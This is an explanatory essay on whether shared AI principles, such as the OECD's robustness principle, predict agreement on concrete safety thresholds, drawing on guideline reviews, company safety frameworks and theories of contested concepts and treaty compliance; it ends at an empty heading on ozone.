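# Does agreement on AI principles predict agreement on concrete safety thresholds?

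## What principles and thresholds are, and what it means for one to predict the other

AI principles are general statements of what artificial intelligence should be or do, for example that it should be transparent, safe or robust. Governments, companies, research institutes and international bodies have published many similar-looking lists of them. A safety threshold is narrower and pairs a condition, such as a model being able to help a novice make a known weapon, with an action that somebody must take once the condition holds, such as withholding the model from release. Actors who agree on the principles may not also agree on the thresholds.

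The question matters because people often take a shared vocabulary as a sign that binding rules are within reach. Campaigners for an international agreement on AI limits, for instance, propose to build it on existing global frameworks and voluntary company commitments. That plan looks good if the signatories of a common declaration go on to choose compatible limits, since most of the remaining work would then be drafting. Otherwise, negotiators would still have to settle nearly everything that a rule contains (what to measure, where to draw the line, who must stop doing what), and they could infer little from a long list of signatures about who would accept a limit that costs money.

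### Principles, thresholds and red lines

A principle does not include a measurable condition. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, contains five principles, from inclusive growth to accountability. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, and its recommendations are political commitments that are not legally binding.

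*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have long had such limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Under the paper's template for AI, a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points, where X and Y still have to be chosen.

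A capability threshold refers to what a model can do. A compute threshold refers to the amount of computation used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it early, but it is only a distant proxy for harm. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers use it mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out models for extra attention. Capability is a better proxy, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Risk is what ultimately matters, but Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of it to be highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds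 when deciding what to build and release.

Not everyone distinguishes these terms. OpenAI's 2023 framework had "risk thresholds" that, as Koessler and colleagues point out, described model capabilities and did not specify the likelihood or severity of harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, uses the phrase for any limit, numerical or verbal, that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers a response. The limit may be based on capabilities, compute, impact or reach, so two organisations could both announce risk thresholds that can't be compared. The narrower usage is more helpful here because it makes clear what an actor has committed to measure.

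A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one when they signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). The commitments require each company to set out thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. Each company can choose whether to express the thresholds as capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment contexts or something else. So the signatories agreed that thresholds should exist, and that it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed one, without agreeing on any particular threshold. Many of the resulting frameworks do not link capabilities to real-world harm. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)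 notes that their risk thresholds are often implicit, so a reader has to infer them from the response, such as a delayed release.

Red lines are prohibitions that hold whatever the benefits of crossing them. A post on the OECD's AI policy site describes them as specific and non-negotiable bans on certain behaviours and uses, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also includes capabilities. Red lines can leave as much open to interpretation as principles do, even though they sound like the firmest of these instruments. For example, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of dialogues among AI scientists, rules out systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but gives no figure for "serious".

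### From the word "robustness" to an action

Turning a principle into an enforceable threshold takes several decisions. One can trace them by following a single word through five steps: the principle, the hazard, the dangerous capability, the test, and the action.

Under the OECD's safety principle, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, so that they work appropriately and pose no "unreasonable" safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, notes that consumer-protection laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to determine how far those laws apply to AI. A government can endorse the principle before deciding this.

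To test robustness, a tester needs to know which hazards a system should withstand, and sources differ on this. The OECD's commentary explains robustness as the ability to withstand adverse conditions, including digital security risks. The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) associates robustness with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and deals with deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the Act the same way and criticise it for using "robustness" inconsistently and without a definition. For Bengio and colleagues, a robust system must also withstand malicious users who try to make it act harmfully. One laboratory might therefore feed a system readings from a broken sensor while another tries to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. Both could truthfully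 report that they had tested robustness, but neither result would cover the hazard that concerned the other laboratory.

Two actors who agree on a hazard, such as a user talking a model out of its safeguards, may still disagree about how capable the model must be without those safeguards before the hazard matters. One may worry as soon as a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a biological weapon, and another only when the model matches a human expert. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests a limit halfway to expert level for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall such a model after release. Even a definition with quantities may leave the threshold unclear. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of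 dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this definition only partial credit, on the grounds that "thousands" is imprecise and that OpenAI does not explicitly tie its capability thresholds to the definition.

A good standard for a test, proposed by Raman and colleagues, is that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. Meeting this standard requires specifying more than a passing score. Many tests measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than with a baseline, which might be an internet search or an older AI model. Using the older model is more lenient, because each release can then pass if it looks only slightly worse than the last. In tests where a team attacks the model, Bengio and colleagues report that the number of attack rounds, the instructions to the attackers and the model's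 access to tools can all change the outcome.

Regulators who agree on the hazard, the capability, the experiment and the number can also reach opposite verdicts if they use different statistical rules. In an invented example, two regulators both set the limit at an uplift of 10 percentage points in the share of novices who complete a dangerous task. A trial gives an estimate of 8 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14. The model passes under the first regulator's rule, which compares the estimate with the limit, but fails under the second's, which uses the upper end of the interval.

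European law is not yet this specific about robustness. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" and instructs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it gives no figure. The requirement applies only from December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and from August 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

A threshold must also specify the **action** that follows when a model fails the test. Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks differ here too. Some provide for deleting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, while others go no further than pausing development. Two companies that use the same test and the same score still have very different obligations if one must add monitoring and the other must stop training.

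Governments can agree at any of these steps and disagree at the next. They can also agree on a later step without agreeing much on the earlier ones. For example, a government that fears cyberattacks and one that fears loss of control over AI could both decide to measure training compute. The EU and the United States both chose that measure but wrote different figures into their rules.

An actor that has set no numerical threshold does not necessarily disagree with one that has. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) treats how specific a requirement should be, and who should specify it, as choices for regulators. A legislature may deliberately write "appropriate level" and leave the figure to a standards body. Comparisons between actors should therefore record missing thresholds separately from conflicting ones, or a shortage of thresholds will look like widespread disagreement.

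### Three things that "predict" can mean

Under the closeness reading, which is the most literal and statistical, principles predict thresholds if actors with more similar principles choose more similar thresholds. To test this, a researcher would score each pair of actors on how similar their principles are and how similar their thresholds are, then check whether the two scores rise together. The data are limited, since Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Twelve companies make 66 pairs, but each company appears in 11 of them, so the pairs are far from independent observations. Even a positive result might not show that principles and thresholds influence each other, because two companies might score as similar on both simply because they have the same regulator.

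People who point to declarations as progress usually mean that agreement on principles comes first and leads to agreed thresholds. The dates are compatible with this. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, and five years later, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. But AI models became far more capable in those five years, which might have pushed governments towards thresholds even without any principles. Better evidence would be a negotiating record showing that the earlier text shaped a later limit, or a comparison with governments that tried to agree on limits without a prior declaration. The outcome also has to be an agreed threshold, since a promise to develop one is still rather general. The absence of a threshold is only weak evidence that principles don't lead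 to thresholds, because one may yet be agreed.

On the survival reading, the question is whether actors who agree at one step still agree at the next. Answering it requires a set of actors that share a principle and a record of how many pairs of them still agree on the hazard, then the capability, the test and the action. If four-fifths of the agreeing pairs still agreed after each of the four transitions from principle to action, only about 41 per cent would agree at every step (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The four-fifths figure is invented, but it shows how wide agreement on a principle can coexist with minority agreement on the action without a large drop at any one transition.

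### When everyone endorses the principle

The closeness reading has a problem that more data of the same kind cannot fix. In an invented example, six actors all endorse robustness, and three of them later accept a common threshold.

| Actor | Endorses "robustness" | Counts deliberate attacks as part of it | Accepts the common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
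| C | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | Yes | No | No |
| F | Yes | No | No |

Someone who knows nothing about actor A should put its chance of accepting the threshold at three in six. Learning that A endorses robustness should not change that estimate, because every actor endorses it. If P(endorse) = 1, then P(accept | endorse) = P(accept). The correlation coefficient is undefined for the same reason. It is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations, and a column of identical answers makes both the covariance and the product zero. An undefined correlation is different from a correlation of zero, which would be evidence that endorsement and acceptance have no linear relationship.

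The third column does vary, and it gives some information about which actors accept the threshold. Two of the three actors that include deliberate attacks accept it, compared with one of the three that don't include them. Six cases would prove nothing in practice, but a researcher could at least test whether this column predicts acceptance.

Real endorsements look much like the second column. According to a document from the Austrian Federal Chancellery, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries had adhered to the OECD's AI principles by December 2023. Comparing these 46 countries with the rest would not cleanly separate states that endorse the principles from states that don't, because the leaders of the G20, which includes non-adherents such as China and India, had welcomed principles drawn from the same text. States outside both groups differ from the adherents in wealth, in alliances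 and in whether they have an AI industry to regulate, and any of these could explain a difference in thresholds.

Universal endorsement of robustness might still be necessary for any common limit, even if it does not help predict who will accept one. Similarly, a fire needs oxygen, but the presence of oxygen does not help anyone guess which of two ordinary rooms will burn. To learn more, a researcher has to measure something on which actors differ, such as how they interpret the principle or what they have spent on it. The alternative is to use the survival reading, which starts from shared endorsement and does not need it to vary.

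## What studies of AI guidelines counted and found

The belief that governments, companies and researchers endorse much the same AI principles rests largely on content analyses, in which researchers collect published guidelines and count how many contain each theme. The best-known is a review of 84 documents by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They found that five principles each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm, which here includes safety), responsibility, and privacy. They also found that the documents' issuers differed over what the principles mean, why they matter, which issues and actors they apply to, and how to put them into practice.

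### How a guideline review works

Jobin and colleagues assembled their own collection of AI guidelines because no central database existed. They found 27 documents on web pages that list guidelines, 28 through Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles", 17 by following references, and 12 by monitoring new publications until April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

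One researcher then attached a short label, or code, to every relevant passage. This produced 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted those 1,180 codes into 11 groups, one for each principle. The group called "transparency", for example, contains passages about explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. The final step was to count the documents in which each group appeared.

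Studies differ in what they count as an appearance. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020) counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they consisted entirely of brief mentions. His sample included a 75-word list of principles from Microsoft and a document of more than 108,000 words from the engineering association IEEE, and each could receive the same single mark for privacy.

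Ienca and Vayena (2020) used a looser rule in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, written for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, to update the 2019 review. They coded passages by hand but added an automated search, mainly to compare regions. In the search, they counted a theme as present if a document contained at least one match for any of the theme's codes. Those codes include "communication" under transparency and "protection" under non-maleficence, so one unrelated use of an ordinary word might have been enough for a theme to count.

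### The counts

In the 2019 review, transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Fewer than half of the documents mentioned beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) or solidarity (6).

In two other large comparisons, *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted 36 documents into eight themes, and *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) sorted 200 into 17. The table's percentages for the 2020 study come from *Worldwide AI ethics*, and those for the 2023 study come from Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*.

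| Study | Documents | Most frequent theme | Theme that includes safety | Any theme in every document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency, 87% | Non-maleficence, 71% | No |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Fairness and non-discrimination, 100% | Safety and security, 81% | Yes, fairness |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Privacy and fairness, 82% each | Safety and cybersecurity, 73% | No |
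| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | Transparency, 87% | Non-maleficence, 72% | No |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Transparency, 82.5% | Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, 78% | No |

The five studies in the table reached similar results, but they are not independent. Ienca and Vayena took documents from the lists compiled by the 2019 review and the Fjeld study, and both Hagendorff and Corrêa and colleagues used an inventory kept by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Some of the agreement between the studies therefore comes from counting the same documents more than once.

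The percentages also depend on how broadly each team defined its categories, because broadening a category can only add documents to it. Trust is a separate principle in the 2019 review and appears in a third of the documents. Corrêa and colleagues grouped trustworthiness with reliability, safety and security, and found that category in 78 per cent. Hagendorff counted transparency in 16 guidelines and explainability in 10. Merging the two, as the other teams did, would give a total between 16 and 22, or 73 to 100 per cent of the sample. The number of shared principles also varies between teams. One review summarised in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reported convergence on 22 principles.

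"Convergence on five principles" does not mean that most documents contain all five. The 2019 totals are compatible with any number from 0 to 47 of the 84 documents naming the full set. Across the documents, a principle is missing 112 times (11 + 16 + 24 + 24 + 37), which is enough for every document to lack at least one.

If someone picks two of the 84 documents at random, the chance that both mention transparency is about 75 per cent (73/84 × 72/83). It is about 51 per cent for non-maleficence and 31 per cent for privacy. In roughly half of all pairs, then, at least one document does not mention avoiding harm, and documents that do mention it may define harm differently. Omitting a principle does not imply opposition to safety. The Norwegian data protection authority's paper, for example, is about AI and privacy, and other principles may have been outside its subject.

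The counts also don't show convergence, in the sense of actors becoming more alike, because each review covers only one point in time. The closest to a second measurement is the 2020 update, in which transparency's share was still 87 per cent. The reviews are better evidence that actors shared a vocabulary in about 2019 than that they were moving towards one.

### Two documents that both count as "transparency"

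Corrêa and colleagues quote two definitions from their category of transparency, explainability and auditability, one of them by the research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The institute favours algorithmic audits and understandable systems. It holds that developers should explain an AI system's decisions "when appropriate", and that users should receive sufficient information about the system's purpose, function, limitations and impact.

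The other is from PwC, an international accounting and consulting firm. PwC says that to trust an AI system, people must be able to look at the underlying models, explore the training data and see the reasoning behind each decision. It also says developers should give prompt explanations to everyone with a stake in the system, adapted to regulators, data scientists, business sponsors and consumers.

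Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications. It publishes a clear description of what the system does and where it fails, allows an audit, and explains its decision to every applicant it rejects. But it keeps the training data secret and does not explain approvals. The bank could reasonably claim to meet Tencent's standard, but it fails PwC's because of the secret data and the unexplained approvals. Each document still counts once toward the total for transparency.

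Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines calling for more disclosure differed greatly on what should be disclosed, from source code to a system's limitations to the amount of money invested in it. Ienca and Vayena distinguished transparency of algorithms, which requires systems whose outputs experts can understand, from transparency of people, which requires developers and officials to avoid secrecy and conflicts of interest. A company could meet either requirement while ignoring the other.

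Other headings have similar gaps. Most documents that mention accountability hold developers responsible for their projects, but Corrêa and colleagues found some that extend responsibility to users and even to algorithms. This is a serious problem for anyone writing a threshold, which has to identify who must act.

### Whose documents, and how independent

The samples lean heavily towards rich, English-speaking countries. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents in the 2019 review, and no African or South American country appeared except through international organisations. Corrêa and colleagues' sample was twice as large but had a similar imbalance, with 58 documents from the United States, 11 from China, one from India and one from all of Africa. The five languages they covered did not include Chinese, and they name language as one likely reason why some regions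 are underrepresented.

Part of the bias comes from searching for "guidelines", because a country that went straight to legislation could look as if it had no position. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states already had data protection and privacy laws. A search for AI principles would not find those laws.

Some organisations also published more than one of the documents counted, so the number of documents that agree on a principle can exceed the number of organisations that do. Of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines, four are annual reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and two are editions of the IEEE document. The 2019 sample contains two documents each from IBM, Microsoft and Intel.

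Borrowing between organisations is harder to measure, though some cases are on record, such as the G20's use of the OECD's text. Citations offer indirect evidence that vocabulary spreads. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a survey of Chinese academic papers, found 110 that referred to some guideline. Of these, 40 referred to the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and 43 to the EU's general data protection law, compared with 28 that referred to guidelines from the Chinese government. Citing a text does not mean adopting it, and academics do not set Chinese policy. Still, two documents may share a phrase because their writers read the same source, and those writers may have quite different limits in mind.

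Priorities also vary with the type of author. In the 2023 review, transparency was the most common theme in government documents (89.5 per cent), reliability in corporate ones (87.5 per cent) and fairness in those from civil society groups (88.2 per cent). These differences are modest, since all three themes were common overall. The groups differ more on how to carry out the principles. In the 2019 review, data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits to improve transparency, while the private sector mostly suggested technical solutions. The choice affects who decides whether a system passes, because an outside auditor can fail it, while a technical method of explanation may leave that decision to the company that built it.

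For setting thresholds, the largest gap in the guidelines is the lack of quantities. Corrêa and colleagues concluded that the field still relied largely on principles "detached from observable metrics or practical implementations". Only 2 per cent of the documents they reviewed offered practical tools, and 98 per cent were guidelines with no legal force. Hagendorff found genuinely technical explanations in two of 22 guidelines.

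A tally that records only whether each guideline mentions a principle can't show disagreement about numbers, even where the guidelines contain them. If one guideline required an error rate below 1 per cent and another allowed 10 per cent, a coder would mark reliability as present in both.

The guidelines also differ from the thresholds in topic. Most thresholds at AI companies concern what very capable future models might do. Fewer than 2 per cent of the documents in the 2023 review dealt mainly with long-term risks, although about half covered both long-term and present-day ones. Hagendorff reported that the guidelines he studied did not discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and thought the omission justifiable because the technology was "purely speculative". However, his sample includes the OpenAI Charter, which is about artificial general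 intelligence. The harms that the 2019 documents mentioned most were discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily harm. A company's record on those harms may be of little use in predicting how it would treat a model that can help someone make a weapon.

### What the reviewers set out to detect

Defenders of these studies can reply that they were designed only to find shared vocabulary. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), Fjeld recalls collecting new sets of principles in early 2018 and noticing "some recurring vocabulary, but how similar was it really?" She wanted a way to compare the documents. Her team's study also describes how interpretations differ across the 47 principles that make up its eight themes. The review *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* states that it maps other people's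 recommendations and makes none of its own.

The Fjeld study's map of terms helps negotiators see which topics everyone is willing to discuss, and it would be odd to fault the study for not measuring compliance. That defence is weaker for reviews with larger ambitions. Jobin and colleagues asked whether agreement was emerging on both principles and the requirements for realising them, and their evidence mostly pointed against agreement on the requirements. Corrêa and colleagues hoped that their 17 principles would indicate minimum requirements for future legislation to protect, but a legislator who took "transparency" from the list would still have to choose between Tencent's version and PwC's, or write another.

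In 2020, Ienca and Vayena, who had helped do the counting, thought that the five common principles could identify priority areas for binding rules. But they also thought public disagreement over such rules was likely, given the "sharp disagreement" over how to interpret and implement the principles. They had no thresholds to examine, so they based this forecast on the differences in interpretation they had found.

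### The OECD principles, a single text with many signatures

The OECD's AI principles avoid several of these problems and are the clearest case of governments endorsing the same principles. Governments adhered to one text, so researchers don't have to judge whether two documents mean the same thing by "transparency", and they count each adherent once.

An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions and elsewhere drafted the OECD's AI principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD's governing council adopted them in May 2019. According to Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the European Union, 42 countries initially signed, including the United States. Several EU members did not sign, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* lists Argentina, Brazil, Colombia,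 Costa Rica, Peru and Romania as the six signatories from outside the OECD.

Cooperation on the principles extends somewhat beyond the adherents. In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of governments then chaired by India, to help put the principles into practice. Senegal and Serbia also take part.

Adherence is not legally binding, but governments are expected to try to implement the principles, according to JD Supra's legal tracker, *AI Watch*. The text leaves them a lot of room in how they do so, and its transparency provision would fit both Tencent's definition and PwC's. Under that provision, organisations that develop or operate AI should provide "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", and should explain the data and logic behind an output "where feasible and useful".

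In 2024 the OECD added a provision to its AI Principles that resembles a threshold. Under this provision, people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system if it risks causing "undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways. This ties an action to a condition, as a threshold would, but does not specify how much harm is undue. The provision also requires only that a means of intervening exist "as appropriate", not that anyone use it. Two governments could both endorse it even if one would shut a system down after a single serious incident and the other only after a hundred.

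Governments that adhere to the OECD's AI principles have implemented them differently. An OECD stocktaking of initiatives reported up to May 2023 describes regulatory approaches ranging from ethics frameworks to laws written specifically for AI. Adherence alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a government will choose binding rules, let alone to the figures those rules will contain. This variation doesn't show that the principles had no influence, because the OECD never asked for uniform regulation.

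### National strategies and the missing study

In the largest recent comparison, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found that 95 had one. They coded 74 documents, leaving out strategies that were not in English or not publicly accessible. Where a country had updated its strategy, they coded each version separately.

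Of the 74 strategies, 68 included ethical use of AI as a principle and 71 supported national AI research. Fewer made more specific or more demanding commitments: 23 included human rights as a goal, fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence".

This pattern is roughly what one would expect if agreement weakened as principles were turned into actions, but it is only suggestive, because a government that leaves human rights out of its AI strategy may protect them through its constitution or other laws. Faveri and Bhasin raise the same possibility for national security, which many countries cover in separate strategies.

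Faveri and Bhasin's regional comparison gives another reason not to equate similar texts with similar preferences. African Union members' strategies matched the Union's continental strategy more closely than EU members' strategies matched the EU's. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that many African governments have little capacity to develop AI policy on their own and so draw heavily on the regional document. If so, the match partly reflects a shortage of officials to write strategies. They also see signs that later strategies followed the language of countries that published early, such as Canada, China and Finland, but they infer this from timing and say the causes remain underexplored.

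Other recent work still uses the older method. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares AI guidelines with model cards, the fact sheets developers publish with their models, and scores each requirement as present or absent. This comparison is closer to practice because model cards describe actual systems, but a requirement still counts as present regardless of the level it sets.

There is little evidence that guidelines change practice. In 2020, Hagendorff asked whether they affect decisions in AI development and answered, "No, most often not." *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) also reported little evidence that such documents had meaningfully changed the design of AI systems, but it relied on a 2019 article for this claim.

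No study seems to have tested whether actors with similar principles also choose similar safety thresholds, though one may exist outside the literature on guidelines. Faveri and Bhasin come closest. They compare principles with goals and approaches in the same documents, but did not code thresholds. The older samples would be hard to reuse for such a test. Of the sixteen companies that promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds, only Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had documents of their own in the 2019 review. Several of the others, including Anthropic and xAI, did not yet exist. Four companies make only six pairs, which is too few for a meaningful correlation.

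## Why agreement in words may or may not carry over to numbers

No known study directly compares actors' principles with their thresholds, so expectations about the link rest on theory and on other fields in which governments moved from a general promise to a specific number. The theories do not all predict the same result, and the best-known precedents, the ozone and climate treaties, turned out very differently.

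### Agreement at one level only

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two kinds of "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree at one level of abstraction and leave other levels unsettled. People can agree on an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it protects. They can also agree on a particular practice while disagreeing about why it is right. For example, two judges might strike down the same ban on a pamphlet, one because open debate helps voters and the other because adults have a right to speak their minds.

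AI principles are agreements on abstract statements. A government worried about biased hiring software and one worried about engineered pandemics can both sign a statement that AI should be safe, because signing does not require either to compromise.

AI companies and other actors may be able to agree on a threshold without agreeing on principles, in which case a declaration of principles would be an optional first step. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argued that when people in legal disputes disagree on an abstraction, they turn to something more specific and can settle the case without agreeing on a theory. Similarly, one AI company may fear terrorism and another may fear lawsuits, yet both could agree to withhold a model that guides novices through making a known pathogen. However, Sunstein was writing mainly about courts, where a judge has to decide the case.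 Nobody forces two AI companies to agree, so they can leave thresholds unsettled as well as principles.

### Words that people keep arguing over

Some disputes about a word go on indefinitely even though each side has respectable arguments. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, used a painting as an example. People who disagree about whether it is painted in oils know what would settle the question, but those who disagree about whether it is a work of art also disagree about what would settle it. Gallie called art, democracy and social justice essentially contested concepts.

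Gallie illustrated such a dispute with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points system or official judges. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, and others in swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they sincerely believe it plays the game best, and they try to persuade everyone else that its speciality matters most. All the teams learned from the same admired predecessor, so they are playing the same game, but they weigh the features of that predecessor's play differently. Gallie thought it impossible to find a general principle for deciding between them.

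He gave seven conditions for a concept of this kind. It must express approval of an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and its standards must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Users must also know that others contest their use of the word. The last two conditions separate a contested concept from a confused one. All users must accept the authority of a common exemplar, as many political movements trace their idea of democracy to the French Revolution, and it must be plausible that competition between users helps to develop what the exemplar achieved.

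"Safe AI" easily meets the first four conditions. It is a term of approval, it covers reliability, resistance to misuse and human control, people rank these differently, and its standards shift as models gain abilities. It is less clear that there is a common exemplar, because there is no AI system that all sides accept as the model of safety. Some disputes about the word may therefore be confusions that better drafting would clear up. Whether "robustness" includes resistance to deliberate attacks looks like one of these, since a rule can set separate requirements for faults and attacks, but drafting would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

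A numerical threshold would be like a points system for Gallie's championship. The speed team would want points for speed, so the old argument would become one about scoring. But people often settle on a practical rule while the larger dispute continues. Political parties with rival ideas of democracy still agree on a voting age, because they can't hold an election without one. Gallie's theory explains well why arguments about meaning persist, but it doesn't show that people can't agree on a number.

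*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) applied Gallie's idea to terms such as "fairness" and "dignity" in AI guidelines. Mittelstadt mainly compares AI development with medicine, whose four classic ethical principles closely resemble those in the guidelines. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe patients a legal duty, whereas an AI company's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into rules, and boards that can take away a doctor's licence, all of which AI development lacked. Even in medicine, detailed rules sometimes came only after abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the US National Research Act of 1974 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study.

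Mittelstadt's central argument is that nobody can deduce a specific requirement from a principle alone, because each step also depends on facts about the technology and its setting, and on a further value judgement. The requirement therefore needs its own justification, even when the principle is widely accepted. He concluded that conflicting practical requirements would "almost certainly emerge".

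The argument about justification is hard to fault, but it does not support the forecast on its own, because people can agree on a rule that their shared principle does not entail. Mittelstadt's evidence on behaviour comes from studies of professional codes. One meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical conduct. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. These studies concern how people behave at work, and governments or companies choosing limits may behave differently. His point that a developer gives up nothing by signing a vague code, and can improve its reputation at once, applies to companies more directly.

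Mittelstadt conceded that AI ethics could count as a success if it produced a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to users. Governments have written many more AI rules since then. But in *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) found no quantitative definition of acceptable risk in the approaches of the European Union, China or the United States.

### Treaties that ask for little

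Even when governments agree on a number, their agreement may not show much. States keep most of their treaties, although few treaties carry serious penalties. Some scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, inferred from this that enforcement matters little. They argued that states usually fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack capacity, or they face social and economic changes beyond their control, and that these states respond better to help and openness than to punishment.

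Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but not the inference that enforcement matters little. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The paper compares them to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and still makes no more mistakes than a better-funded rival. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its record doesn't show that rehearsals are useless.

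Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth of cooperation as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They model two states that each start with a 100 per cent tariff and could agree to cut it. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, so deterring cheating takes a heavier punishment. In their example, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the reasoning applies wherever each side would gain by cheating while the other complies.

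States can agree on a shallow number, one that requires little change in what they are already doing. In their interim agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building no new ones, and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. An environmental plan for the Mediterranean was even shallower, winning consensus by leaving out any meaningful restriction on dumping.

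The history of oil pollution at sea shows that a rule's success depends heavily on what it measures and what happens to those who break it. Between 1954 and 1978, international limits on oil discharges from tankers had little success, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. In 1978 the International Maritime Organization began to require separate ballast tanks instead. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Governments had the same aim throughout, but a missing tank is much easier to detect than oil released far out at sea. Downs and colleagues stress that detection would have achieved little without the threat of detention.

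### Ozone: from "adverse effects" to a schedule of cuts

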